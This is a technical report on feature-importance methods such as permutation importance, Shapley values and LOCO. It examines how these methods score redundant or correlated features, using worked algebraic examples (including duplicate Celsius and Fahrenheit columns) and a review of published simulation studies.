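# Redundancy collapse as an axiom for feature importance, and why permutation methods fail it

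## What is feature importance, and what is the difficulty when two features carry the same information?

Feature importance, or attribution, is a number that a method assigns to each input, or feature, of a predictive model to indicate how much that feature matters. Analysts use these numbers to explain why a bank's model refused a loan, or to choose which genes to study next. The numbers become hard to interpret when two features carry the same information. For example, a weather table might list temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Since F = 1.8C + 32, anyone who has one column can compute the other, and it is not obvious how much credit each should get.

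Suppose a utility fits a model of daily electricity demand to that table, in a cold place where demand falls by 9 units for each extra degree Celsius. The fitted model could be 500 − 9C, 660 − 5F, 580 − 4.5C − 2.5F or 340 − 18C + 5F. All four give the same prediction on every day that can occur, but the Celsius column has a weight of −9 in the first and zero in the second. An analyst could reasonably give both columns full credit, because either is enough on its own, or give both none, because the utility could delete either one without loss. It would also seem reasonable to give each column half the credit, or to credit only the column that appears in the formula. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses the two temperature scales to motivate an axiom for explanation methods called redundancy-collapse consistency, based on the idea that recording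 a quantity twice should not change which factor counts as important.

### What an importance score can be about

Some scores are local, which means they concern a single prediction, such as how far one applicant's income pushed the bank's model towards a refusal. Others are global and concern a whole dataset, such as how much the model's accuracy across all applicants depends on income.

A separate distinction, between scores that describe the model and scores that describe the data, matters more for the temperature columns. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with two cases. In one, a bank has turned down an applicant who wants to know what to change. Only the features that the bank's model uses can help, so a feature that the model ignores should score zero. In the other, a biologist trains a model on gene expression in leukaemia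 patients to find out which genes determine the response to a drug. She isn't interested in that particular model, since many others would have fitted. She would rather spread credit over all the correlated genes that are informative than give it only to the few that the model picked. The paper calls the bank's kind of score "true to the model" and the biologist's kind "true to the data".

A feature's importance in the population and its importance to a fitted model can differ without either being wrong. If the utility's formula is 660 − 5F, a score that is true to the model gives Celsius zero, even though Celsius predicts demand exactly as well as Fahrenheit. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) uses separate symbols for a variable's importance in the population and the importance that a fitted model induces.

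### Permutation importance

One of the oldest and most popular global scores is computed by shuffling a column. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced it for the random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the rows and then vote. The rows outside a tree's sample are "out-of-bag" for that tree and serve as its test data. For a feature m, the procedure is as follows.

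1. Grow a tree and collect its out-of-bag rows.
2. Shuffle the values of feature m among those rows, leaving every other column alone.
3. Run the altered rows down the tree and save the class that comes out for each.
4. Do this for every tree. Then give each row the class with the most out-of-bag votes, and compare it with the true class.
5. Report the percentage by which the resulting error rate exceeds the out-of-bag error rate on unshuffled data.

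The score can be computed for any model, not only trees. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) defines it for any model f and any loss L, which measures how bad a prediction is. The score is the sum, over all rows, of the loss after the shuffle minus the loss of the original prediction. The model is not retrained. The shuffle preserves the column's own distribution (its mean, spread and extremes) but removes its relationship to the rest of the row. In the weather table, a January day with 28 in the Fahrenheit column may receive a Celsius reading of 31 from a day in July.

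With unlimited data, shuffling a column amounts to replacing the feature with an independent draw from the feature's own distribution. For a model with two features, let X1′ be a draw that has the same distribution as X1 but is independent of X2 and of the outcome Y. The permutation importance of X1 is

PI(X1) = E[L(Y, f(X1′, X2))] − E[L(Y, f(X1, X2))],

where E stands for the average over the population. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the loss after the replacement the switched loss. They mostly work with the ratio of switched to original loss, under the name "model reliance": a value of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Many of their results look similar for the difference. Their estimator also varies slightly from Breiman's. He uses one random permutation, whereas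 they average over every way of pairing one row's X1 with another row's X2 and Y, which takes out the luck of a single shuffle.

### Other ways to withhold a feature

Marginal resampling replaces X1 with a draw that ignores the other features, which can produce rows that nobody could ever observe. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both pregnancy status and gender. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the calculation include predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Conditional resampling avoids such rows by drawing the replacement from the distribution of X1 given the other features in the same row, so a man's row can only receive "not pregnant". The rest of the calculation stays the same. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines conditional feature importance as the increase in the same fitted model's average test loss after this kind of replacement. Conditional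 resampling requires the extra step of estimating the conditional distribution first.

Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, removes the feature altogether. The analyst refits the model without X1 and records how far the loss rises. Fisher and colleagues point out that this score compares two different models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on X1. They call it "algorithm reliance" because the two models share a fitting algorithm. In a variant, the analyst shuffles the column and retrains on the shuffled data, which keeps the number of columns the same. The choice between shuffling and refitting can change how features rank, even on ordinary data. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features over 731 days and scored the features both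 ways. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 made the top six on both lists, but in a different order.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the payoff from a set S of features. The features join one at a time, each receives the rise in v at the moment it joins, and the Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders. With two features there are only two orders, so

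φ(X1) = ½ [v({X1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({X1, X2}) − v({X2})].

A feature's Shapley value then depends on the choice of v. If v is the model's output for one row, the score is local, as with the widely used SHAP method. If v is the reduction in expected loss, the score is global and is called SAGE. Evaluating a model also requires values for the features not yet included, which either kind of resampling can supply. Chen and colleagues call the results interventional Shapley values (marginal resampling) and observational Shapley values (conditional resampling). Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define a version without a fitted model, where v(S) is the improvement of the best possible predictor from S over the best constant guess.

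Mutual information also doesn't require a model. I(Y; X1) measures how much knowing X1 reduces uncertainty about Y, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(Y; X1 | X2), measures how much X1 reduces the uncertainty that remains once X2 is known. To borrow an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor might want the first to learn which biomarkers are related to a disease, and the second to decide whether one more blood test is worth running once the other results are in.

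How well a feature predicts Y on its own can be higher or lower than how much it adds to the other features. Let Y equal X1, and let X2 be X1 plus a little noise. Then X2 is informative about Y but adds nothing once X1 is known. Now let X1 and X2 be two independent fair coin flips, and let Y record whether they differ. Neither flip alone helps predict Y, but together they determine it.

### The running example

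A small artificial case makes it possible to work out all of these scores exactly. Let X1 and Z be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and let

X2 = α X1 + √(1 − α²) Z.

Sengupta and colleagues use this construction for a redundant feature, with α as the level of redundancy. The square root keeps the variance of X2 at α² + (1 − α²) = 1, which makes α the correlation between X1 and X2. At α = 0 the features are unrelated, and as α approaches 1 the noise shrinks to zero and X2 becomes a copy of X1.

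At α = 0.9, X1 and X2 are already near-copies. If X2 is 2, then X1 follows a normal distribution with mean 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.44. A conditional draw for X1 comes from this narrow distribution, whereas a marginal draw comes from the standard normal distribution and is negative half the time.

The outcome is Y = X1 + X2 + ε, where ε is standard normal noise independent of everything else. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, and the loss is the squared error. The prediction differs from the outcome only by ε, so the expected loss is 1 (the variance of ε) for every α, and no model can do better. The variance of the predictable part of Y, X1 + X2, is 2 + 2α, so it doubles from 2 to 4 as X2 becomes a copy of X1. Any comparison of scores across values of α has to account for this increase.

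### Why near-copies leave the weights open

In the running example the weights of 1 and 1 hold by assumption. A model that someone trains on such data may look rather different. Take the family

f_t(x1, x2) = (1 + t) x1 + (1 − t) x2,

in which t is the amount of weight that has moved from X2 to X1. Its predictions differ from those of x1 + x2 by t(x1 − x2), and since Var(X1 − X2) = 2(1 − α), its expected loss is

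1 + 2t²(1 − α).

When the features are independent, putting all the weight on X1 (t = 1, so the model is 2x1) triples the loss from 1 to 3. At α = 0.99, the same change raises the loss by 0.02. At α = 1, the loss is the same for every t, as with the four temperature formulas.

The training data therefore barely constrain t. In an ordinary least-squares fit to n rows, the estimate of t scatters around zero with a variance of roughly 1/(2n(1 − α)). For 1,000 rows and α = 0.999, the variance is one half, and fitted weights of 1.7 and 0.3 would not be unusual. Ewald and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with 10,000 rows. Two of their features were near-copies of each other and had no connection with the outcome, yet their linear model contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. The two parts almost cancel on real rows, and the model explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the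 test data.

Many models can fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. Fisher and colleagues stress that two analysts' models may then rely on entirely different inputs. They define a Rashomon set as all models whose expected loss is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's loss. In the running example, with a tolerance of 0.01, the weight on X1 within the family f_t can range from 0.93 to 1.07 when α is 0, and from 0.29 to 1.71 when α is 0.99. The range grows without limit as α approaches 1.

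The fitting procedure determines which of these models an analyst gets. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) shows how for linear models with two identical features and a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is 2 for weights of 1 and 1 but 4 for weights of 2 and 0, so ridge always splits the weight evenly. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 in both cases. Every split into non-negative parts therefore has the same penalty, and the choice among them gives no information about the data. The paper's elastic net adds some of the ridge penalty to the lasso, which is enough to restore the even split.

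Breiman noted that a random forest picks two identical variables about equally often. Shuffling the values of either one then raises the error rate by the same amount, although a forest that already has one gains nothing from the other. He found a milder form of this problem in a diabetes dataset, where shuffling ranked variable 2 as by far the most important, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. A forest with variable 2 alone misclassified 29.7 per cent of the test cases. Adding variable 6 reduced the error to 26.4 per cent, but adding the higher-ranked variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4 per cent, because variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2.

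## Why does permutation importance fail the axiom?

Sengupta and colleagues argue in Proposition 62 that permutation importance violates redundancy collapse when features are correlated or redundant. The proposition is in an appendix where they check common explanation methods against four axioms, one of which is redundancy collapse. The other three concern small changes to the input, the model and the data distribution, and permutation importance satisfies them if the loss is bounded and the model is smooth.

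The redundancy part of the proof is short and doesn't compute a score. It requires that when X_j becomes redundant with X_i, their importances "should collapse appropriately". Shuffling X_i replaces it with an independent draw X_i′. If the two features are highly correlated, this destroys their joint structure as well as the information in X_i. For example, the model f(x_i, x_j) = x_i + x_j then has to predict from pairs (X_i′, X_j) that are atypical of the data, and its loss rises sharply. That rise need not vanish as the correlation approaches 1, so the importance of X_i does not collapse.

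Shuffling does create atypical pairs, and they are common in the running example. The gap X1 − X2 has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − α)) in real rows and √2 in shuffled ones. At α = 0.99, these are 0.14 and 1.41, so the gap is more than three times the real-row standard deviation in about 76 per cent of shuffled rows, compared with 0.3 per cent of real rows. (These figures, and all later ones for the running example and the temperature table, are original calculations.) In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) distinguish unlikely inputs from physically or logically impossible ones.

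The last step of the proof is weaker. It takes "collapse" to mean that the importance goes to zero, which is only one possible reading of the axiom. The axiom's formal statement instead requires the scores that remain after deleting X_j's score to match the scores after merging the two features into one. The proof never scores the merged feature, and its example leaves the outcome and the loss unspecified. The summary table in the same appendix is also less definite than the proposition. It marks permutation importance with the symbols for both conditional compliance and provable failure, with the comment that correlated features can share or steal importance. By October 2026 the same group had softened its position. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, a paper about their own importance score, write only that permutation importance "can be biased or difficult to interpret"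 when predictors are correlated, and attribute disagreements between methods to differences in what the methods measure.

The proposition also treats correlation as redundancy, but highly correlated features need not be redundant. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a label z that is either 1 or −1. One feature is the label plus noise, x1 = z + η, and the other is the noise alone, x2 = η. The feature x2 is independent of the label, yet x1 − x2 recovers the label exactly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between the features is 0.995, but neither is redundant. In a more general version, where the two noises are only partly correlated, Wilming and colleagues derive the permutation score of x2 under the optimal classifier and find it positive whenever the correlation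 is not zero. They count this as an error because they require an important feature to have some statistical association with the target. Someone who holds the redundancy axiom has no reason to agree, since x2 supplies information that x1 lacks. A high correlation is therefore not enough to show that a score ought to collapse, because the outcome may depend on the small part in which the features differ.

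### Scores in the running example

In the running example the outcome is Y = X1 + X2 + ε and the model is x1 + x2. After a shuffle of X1, the error is

Y − (X1′ + X2) = X1 − X1′ + ε.

X2 cancels, leaving three independent terms that each have variance 1, so the expected loss is 3. The loss before the shuffle was 1, so X1 scores 2, and by symmetry so does X2. The calculation doesn't involve α, so the scores are the same for unrelated features and for exact copies.

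The same steps show that, for any weight w, if a linear model is the best possible predictor and gives that weight to a feature with variance V, the feature scores 2w²V. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove more generally that when the outcome is a sum of one term per feature plus noise, a feature's score is twice the variance of its term. Hooker and Mentch prove the counterpart for a least-squares fit to a finite sample, again whatever the correlation. The factor of 2 arises because shuffling removes the right value and replaces it with a wrong one that has the same spread, and both changes add to the error.

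At α = 1 the two columns are identical, and merging them gives the model 2x. The merged feature has a weight of 2, so its score is 8. For exact copies, the demand that importances collapse together can mean at least four different things, and the table checks the scores against each. The proof of Proposition 62 relies on the vanishing reading, while the axiom's formal statement is the drop-and-compare reading.

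| Reading | Requirement at α = 1 | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Exact copies have equal scores | 2 and 2 | Holds |
| Vanishing | A redundant feature scores zero | 2, not 0 | Fails |
| Drop-and-compare | Once one copy's score is deleted, the other's matches the merged feature's | 2 against 8 | Fails |
| Sum-and-compare | The copies' scores add up to the merged feature's | 4 against 8 | Fails |

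The gap between 2 and 8 comes from the squared loss. When only one copy is wrong, the other still contributes its half of the prediction correctly, so the error is half as large as in the merged model and the squared error is a quarter as large. Rescaling the scores does not help. Dividing them all by the variance of Y still leaves each copy with a quarter of the merged feature's score, and the ratio of switched to original loss that Fisher and colleagues prefer is 3 for each copy and 9 for the merged feature.

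If there is no noise (ε = 0) and the loss is absolute error, each copy scores about 1.13 and the merged feature about 2.26, so the copies' scores add up to the merged feature's and sum-and-compare passes. It fails in the running example partly because the loss there is squared error. Under absolute error, drop-and-compare still fails, by a factor of two instead of four, and neither copy's score is zero.

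A reader of the wider literature may have met the claim that permutation scores fall as features become more correlated, which seems to contradict a constant score of 2. Gregorutti and colleagues derive such a fall for two normal features of variance 1. If each has covariance τ with the outcome and their correlation is ρ, each scores

2(τ / (1 + ρ))².

As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the score drops from 2τ² to τ²/2. They attribute the drop to the other feature still carrying similar information when one is shuffled. But they hold τ fixed, so the best weights, τ/(1 + ρ), must shrink as ρ grows. The running example holds the weights fixed instead, and each feature's covariance with the outcome rises to 1 + α. Putting τ = 1 + α and ρ = α into their formula gives 2 at every α. So whether correlation lowers the score depends on what is held fixed. The score doesn't go to zero in either version. Even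 with τ fixed, a feature without a copy would score 2τ², four times the score of each of two copies, the same ratio as 8 to 2.

### Different formulas for the same predictions

So far equality has survived, but only because the model happened to weight the two copies equally. Consider again the family of models that shift weight from one feature to the other, now with the letter c for the amount shifted:

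f_c(x1, x2) = (1 + c) x1 + (1 − c) x2.

At α = 1, every member predicts 2x on every real row, whatever c is. The weight rule gives permutation scores of 2(1 + c)² for X1 and 2(1 − c)² for X2. The scores are 2 and 2 for c = 0, 8 and 0 for c = 1 (where the model is 2x1), and 200 and 128 for c = 9 (where the model is 10x1 − 8x2). Dropping both features and always predicting the average outcome would raise the loss by only 4, so a score of 200 is fifty times what the two features are worth together.

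Equality now fails too, under any loss. The model 2x1 ignores x2, so shuffling x2 changes none of its predictions and X2's score is zero, while X1's score stays positive.

The same thing happens with the weather table. Here are the permutation scores of its four equivalent demand formulas under squared loss, as percentages of the score temperature would have if the table listed it once.

| Demand formula | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Sum |
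|---|---|---|---|
| 500 − 9C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 660 − 5F | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 580 − 4.5C − 2.5F | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 340 − 18C + 5F | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The weather and the demand are the same in every row of this table. Yet the importance of the Celsius column can be zero or four times that of temperature itself, depending on how someone wrote the formula.

Within the family f_c, equality holds only at c = 0. The scores add up to 4 + 4c², which equals the merged score of 8 only when one copy has all the weight (c = 1 or c = −1). The two scores cannot both be zero, because the weights always add up to 2. No member of the family satisfies both equality and sum-and-compare, so an analyst could not solve the problem by picking a better formula.

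Ridge regression splits the weight evenly, so the two copies get equal scores. The lasso can return any split from c = −1 to c = 1, so X1 can get any score from 0 to 8.

Exact copies are rare in practice, but near-copies cause the same problem. For α below 1, the scores are 2(1 + c)(1 + cα) and 2(1 − c)(1 − cα). As α approaches 1, these scores change only slightly for a given c, but the data determine c less precisely. The fitted weights of 1.7 and 0.3 from earlier (1,000 rows, α = 0.999) would give permutation scores of about 5.8 and 0.18 to two features that play identical roles in producing the outcome.

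This qualifies a claim by Hooker and Mentch, who argue that permutation scores mislead only when correlated features are used with a flexible learner, such as a random forest or a neural network. In their simulations with a correlation of 0.9, linear models ranked the features correctly. Those simulations had 2,000 rows and very little noise, so the weights could be estimated precisely. When the features are closer copies or the data are noisier, a linear model's permutation scores can mislead too.

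### Scores that depend only on the data and the predictions

The trouble with f_c is not peculiar to linear models. A short argument shows which kinds of score can have it and which cannot.

Suppose a score depends only on the joint distribution of the features X1 and X2, the prediction f(X1, X2) and the outcome Y in real rows. If X2 is an exact copy of X1, every model f_c predicts 2X1 in every real row, so the joint distribution is the same for every c, and so is the score.

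Now suppose also that the score ignores labels, meaning that if the two columns trade places, their scores trade places and nothing else happens. Write P for the prediction and S1 and S2 for the scores of the column listed first and the column listed second. Ignoring labels means that

S1(X1, X2, P) = S2(X2, X1, P).

When the columns are identical, swapping them leaves every row unchanged. So S2(X2, X1, P) equals S2(X1, X2, P), and therefore S1 = S2, which means exact copies must receive equal scores. The same argument holds if the outcome and any number of other features are included alongside P.

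Both assumptions are necessary. A rule that gives all the shared credit to the leftmost column depends only on the joint distribution, but it uses the order of the columns and so treats copies unequally. The argument shows that copies get equal credit but doesn't determine how much. The mutual information between each feature and the prediction gives both copies full credit, and conditional mutual information gives both none, though both measures depend only on the joint distribution.

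Cohort Shapley fits the argument, and Mase and colleagues advocate it because it uses only observed rows. To explain the prediction for one row, it selects a cohort of rows that resemble the target on one or more features and records how the cohort's average prediction changes as more features are matched. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) lists among the method's advantages that identical predictors get equal scores, rather than scores "subject to details of which black box model was chosen" or to the random seed used to fit it.

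Permutation importance ignores labels, since it treats every column in the same way. Yet it gives the copies in 2x1 scores of 8 and 0. It must therefore depend on something outside the joint distribution, and rewriting the model shows what:

f_c(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + c(x1 − x2).

The number c appears only in the last term. When the features are exact copies, this term is zero on every real row. Shuffling makes x1 and x2 differ, which gives the term a variance of 2c² on the shuffled rows. So c affects the score only through predictions for rows that do not exist, such as a day that is both 31 °C and 28 °F. The same holds for every method that uses marginal resampling, including interventional Shapley values. An analyst who wants to describe the formula itself may welcome this sensitivity, but it means that copies are not guaranteed to score alike.

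Gregorutti and colleagues state that the population version of permutation importance depends only on the joint distribution of the features and the outcome. They can say this because they assume the model is the best possible predictor, the average of Y given X1 and X2. For α below 1, the running example has only one such predictor. When X2 is an exact copy of X1, that average is defined only for pairs with x1 = x2, and all extensions to other pairs predict equally well. Their formula for normal features accordingly assumes that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

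The same gap arises in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), which studies how errors in a fitted model carry over into its importance scores. Low loss on real inputs is no evidence of low loss on permuted ones, so the paper's result for permutation importance needs an extra assumption, support positivity, which conditional resampling does not need. The running example satisfies this assumption when α is below 1, because the normal features can in principle take any pair of values, but not at α = 1, where nearly all shuffled rows are impossible.

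### Small changes in predictions, large changes in scores

A stricter question is whether two models that almost agree on the data receive almost the same scores. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) answers this question for Shapley values and similar game-theoretic scores. It treats an explanation method as a map from models to scores, and measures the distance between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on real data. For f_0 and f_c that distance is |c|√(2(1 − α)), which shrinks to zero as X2 becomes a copy of X1.

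With conditional resampling, the Shapley values never change more than the predictions do. Marginal resampling has no such limit, and their theorem distinguishes two ways it can fail.

- Shuffling may produce rows in a region where real data have probability zero. Two models can then agree on all the data and still receive different scores, so the scores are not a function of the model's behaviour on data at all. The only escape is if every model that is zero on the data also receives zero scores. The family f_c fails this test at α = 1: the difference between f_c and f_0 is c(x1 − x2), which is zero on the data but has marginal Shapley values of cX1 and −cX2.
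- Shuffled rows may all be possible, but some combinations may be far rarer in real data than after a shuffle. If there is no limit to how much rarer, in a sense that the theorem makes precise, the map from models to scores is discontinuous. An arbitrarily small change in predictions can then produce an arbitrarily large change in scores.

The precise condition for discontinuity concerns a range A of values for one feature and a range B for another. It requires that

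[P(A) P(B) / P(A and B)] × [P(A) + P(B)]

can be made as large as one likes by a suitable choice of A and B. In the running example this is possible for every α strictly between 0 and 1. Let A be "X1 is above s" and B be "X2 is below zero". B has probability one half, but among rows with X1 above s, the share with X2 below zero goes to zero as s grows. The expression then grows without limit. So the scores are already discontinuous at a correlation of 0.1, although the models that exploit this at low correlations have to behave strangely in remote corners of the data. For plain linear models the trouble becomes serious only when the features are near-copies.

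Miroshnikov and colleagues give a linear example of this kind. Each of two features equals a common standard normal variable plus independent noise with a small standard deviation δ, and the model is (x1 − x2)/√δ. The average squared prediction on real data is 2δ, whereas the squared Shapley values of the two features add up to about 2/δ. At δ = 0.01, these are 0.02 and about 200. As δ shrinks, the model's predictions approach zero, while the Shapley values meant to explain them grow without limit.

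The theorem covers Shapley-type values for a model's output, not the rise in loss after a shuffle. But the running example shows that permutation importance is discontinuous in the same sense. With α = 0.9999 and c = 10, the model is 11x1 − 9x2. Its expected loss is 1.02, compared with 1 for x1 + x2, but its permutation score for X1 is 242, compared with 2. If c = (1 − α)^(−1/4), then as α approaches 1, the extra loss, 2√(1 − α), goes to zero while the score goes to infinity.

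This casts doubt on another part of Proposition 62. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that permutation importance satisfies their axiom about changes to the model, which they describe informally as stability under retraining when predictive behaviour changes a little. They prove that the score changes smoothly with the model's parameters. But moving c from 0 to 10 changes the parameters a lot and the predictions very little, and retraining on near-copies can produce such changes. If the axiom means what its informal description suggests, permutation importance fails it for the same reason that it fails redundancy collapse. The proposition assumes a bounded loss, unlike the squared error used here. A bound would limit how far the score can jump, but x2 would still score zero in the model 2x1 and more than zero in x1 + x2.

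### Credit spread over many copies

Large opposing weights make redundant features look too important, but a training method that spreads the weight evenly makes them look less important than they are. Suppose a total weight of w is split equally among k exact copies of a feature, each with variance 1. Each copy has weight w/k and a score of 2w²/k². The scores add up to 2w²/k, whereas shuffling all the copies together, so that they stay identical, gives 2w².

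With w = 2 and ten copies, each copy scores 0.08. These scores sum to 0.8, only a tenth of the group's score of 8 as a whole. An unrelated feature with the same variance and a weight of 0.25 scores 0.125, so it ranks above every copy, even though the quantity the copies record has eight times as much weight in the model. An analyst who deleted every feature with a score below 0.1 would delete all ten copies, and the loss of even the best refitted model would rise by 4.

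Gregorutti and colleagues derive the same dilution for features that are correlated but not identical. If p normal features of variance 1 all have covariance τ with the outcome and correlation ρ with one another, each scores

2(τ / (1 − ρ + pρ))²,

which approaches 2τ²/p² as ρ approaches 1. A correlation of one half is enough to produce much of the effect. With τ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.44 for two features and 0.001 for 62 (own calculation), and the scores that they computed from random forests over this range followed the curve.

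The dilution can hide the best predictor in a dataset. In one simulation by Gregorutti and colleagues, two near-copies, correlated at 0.9 with each other, each had an association of 0.7 with the outcome. Four independent features each had an association of 0.6, and several others were irrelevant. The formula gives scores of about 0.27 for each near-copy and 0.72 for each independent feature (own calculation). The forests also ranked both near-copies below all four weaker features. A procedure that computed this ranking once and then eliminated features from the bottom up would have selected the better predictor only in fifth place. Gregorutti and colleagues recommend refitting the forest and recomputing the scores after each elimination. Once one near-copy is removed, the formula gives the other a score of 0.98, and in the simulation it rose to first place.

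## How large is the failure in trained models?

The weights of a linear model determine its permutation scores, so the errors in the running example follow from algebra. A random forest or a neural network has no such weights, so experimenters have to train one and measure its scores. They have found both scores that are too high and scores that are too low for correlated features, sometimes at the same level of correlation.

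### Inflated scores

The early evidence came from random forests. According to Hooker and Mentch, Strobl and colleagues found in 2007 that out-of-bag permutation scores favour features that are correlated with others or have many categories. In 2010 Nicodemus and colleagues ran a large simulation and also found that the scores overestimate the importance of correlated predictors. Other studies from the same years suggested the opposite. Archer and Kimes (2008) reported that the scores became worse at identifying the most relevant variables as correlation rose, and Toloşi and Lengauer (2011) observed that a strong predictor in a correlated group could score below a weaker one outside it. Gregorutti and colleagues reviewed this work in 2013 and wrote that there was no consensus on how correlation affects importance scores.

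Hooker and Mentch tested the question on data for which they knew the answer. Their outcome was

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5x7 + 0.8x8 + 1.2x9 + 1.5x10 + ε,

where every feature was uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent, except that x1 and x2 had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. On 2,000 rows they trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with a single layer of 20 hidden units. They then ranked the features by permutation score and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

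With independent features, all three learners ranked the features correctly, with x1 to x5 tied. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked x1 and x2 above x9, whose coefficient is 20% larger. The linear model's ranking did not change.

Ranks give only a lower bound on the error. Under the true function, a feature with weight w scores w²/6 in this design, which is 0.17 for x1 and 0.24 for x9. If x9's score is accurate, x1 can outrank it only if x1's score is at least 44 per cent too high. (This and the later calculations for published simulations are this report's own.)

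In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch cut the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, so that both should rank below x3, x4 and x5, and varied the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, any correlation between x1 and x2 lifted them above the three stronger features. As the sample grew, this error disappeared when the correlation was weak but only shrank when it was strong. With a strong correlation, their average rank never fell below 5 on a scale where 10 is the most important feature, although the coefficients imply a rank of 4.

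In the simplest of their simulations, the outcome was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 had no effect on it. The correlation parameter was again 0.9, and each forest was trained on 200 rows. Because x2 adds nothing once x1 is known, it is redundant in the strict sense, and its permutation score under the true function is zero. The forests still gave x2 too much importance.

The failure comes from the corners of the square where one feature is high and the other low, because almost no training rows fall there. A tree's prediction in a corner is an average over rows from either the end of the data where x1 and x2 are both high or the end where both are low. Shuffling x2 alone can therefore move a row from a group with high outcomes to a group with low ones. With neural networks, the problem is erratic predictions in the corners, which raise the loss after a shuffle. When Hooker and Mentch trained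 100 networks on such data, these predictions varied widely from one network to the next.

The methods also disagreed on real data, where a forest predicted the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by out-of-bag permutation but low when the forest was retrained after shuffling. An analyst who used the first ranking to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which would probably have been a mistake if the second ranking is the better guide. Because nobody knows the true importances in a real dataset, this comparison can't show which ranking is right, and it is weaker evidence than the simulations. It does show that the choice of method can matter in practice.

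### Diluted scores

scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a tutorial for a widely used Python library, contains a striking example of the opposite error. A forest of 100 trees classifies cases in a breast-cancer dataset with 97 per cent accuracy on test data. Yet shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012, and on the test data the changes look like chance. Taken at face value, the scores mean that a highly accurate model has no important features. The forest can make up for the loss of one column with information from correlated columns.

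Redundancy may not be the whole explanation, because the tutorial measures loss by accuracy. Gregorutti and colleagues point out that in classification, a shuffle affects the score only if it changes the predicted class. Suppose 95 of 100 trees vote for one class, and shuffling a column reduces this to 70. The predicted class is the same, so the column scores zero for that row. A loss based on the predicted probabilities would reflect the lost votes.

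The tutorial addresses this by grouping the features before scoring them. It computes the rank correlation between every pair, builds a tree of clusters from the correlations, and cuts the tree at a threshold that the analyst picks by eye. It keeps one feature from each cluster. A new forest trained on those features again reaches 97 per cent accuracy, so the discarded features added little to the ones kept. The analyst can then compute permutation scores for a model in which fewer features can substitute for one another.

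This works only if correlated features are also redundant, and the clustering uses neither the outcome nor the sign of the correlation. Gregorutti and colleagues consider two features that both have covariance τ with the outcome but whose correlation with each other, ρ, is negative. Their formula for the score, 2(τ/(1 + ρ))², gives each feature more importance than it would have alone, because each masks the other's effect and a good model has to use both. With τ = 0.2, ρ = −0.9 and an outcome of variance 1, the two features explain 80 per cent of the variance together, and either one explains 4 per cent alone. The tutorial's procedure would put them in one cluster and discard one.

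The harm to feature selection also appears in classification, and at low correlations. Gregorutti and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 rows and 200 variables, of which six were relevant and slightly correlated. Until few variables were left, eliminating them by a fixed ranking worked about as well as recomputing the scores each time. With two variables left, the average validation error was 23 per cent for the fixed ranking and 4.2 per cent for the recomputed one.

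The evidence on this point is mixed. Svetnik and colleagues earlier compared the two procedures on a real dataset and preferred the fixed ranking, but they did not examine the role of correlation.

### Inflated or diluted compared with what?

Near-copies with a correlation of 0.9 ranked too high in Hooker and Mentch's random forest but too low in the study by Gregorutti and colleagues. Much of this disagreement comes from the studies' different standards for judging the scores.

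Hooker and Mentch judge the features by their coefficients, so x1 and x3, which both have a coefficient of 1, should tie. But x1 is a much better predictor than x3 on its own, because x1 also roughly predicts what x2 contributes. Its covariance with the outcome is about 1.9 times that of x3, and larger than that of x10, which has the highest coefficient. By predictive value alone, x1 and x2 should come first, and the linear model underrates them.

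Gregorutti and colleagues fixed the covariances instead, and made them higher for the near-copies than for the independent features, so the near-copies' low rank looks like dilution. But the near-copies' weights in the best linear model are only 0.37, compared with 0.6 for the independent features, so someone judging importance by coefficients would see nothing wrong with the forest's ranking.

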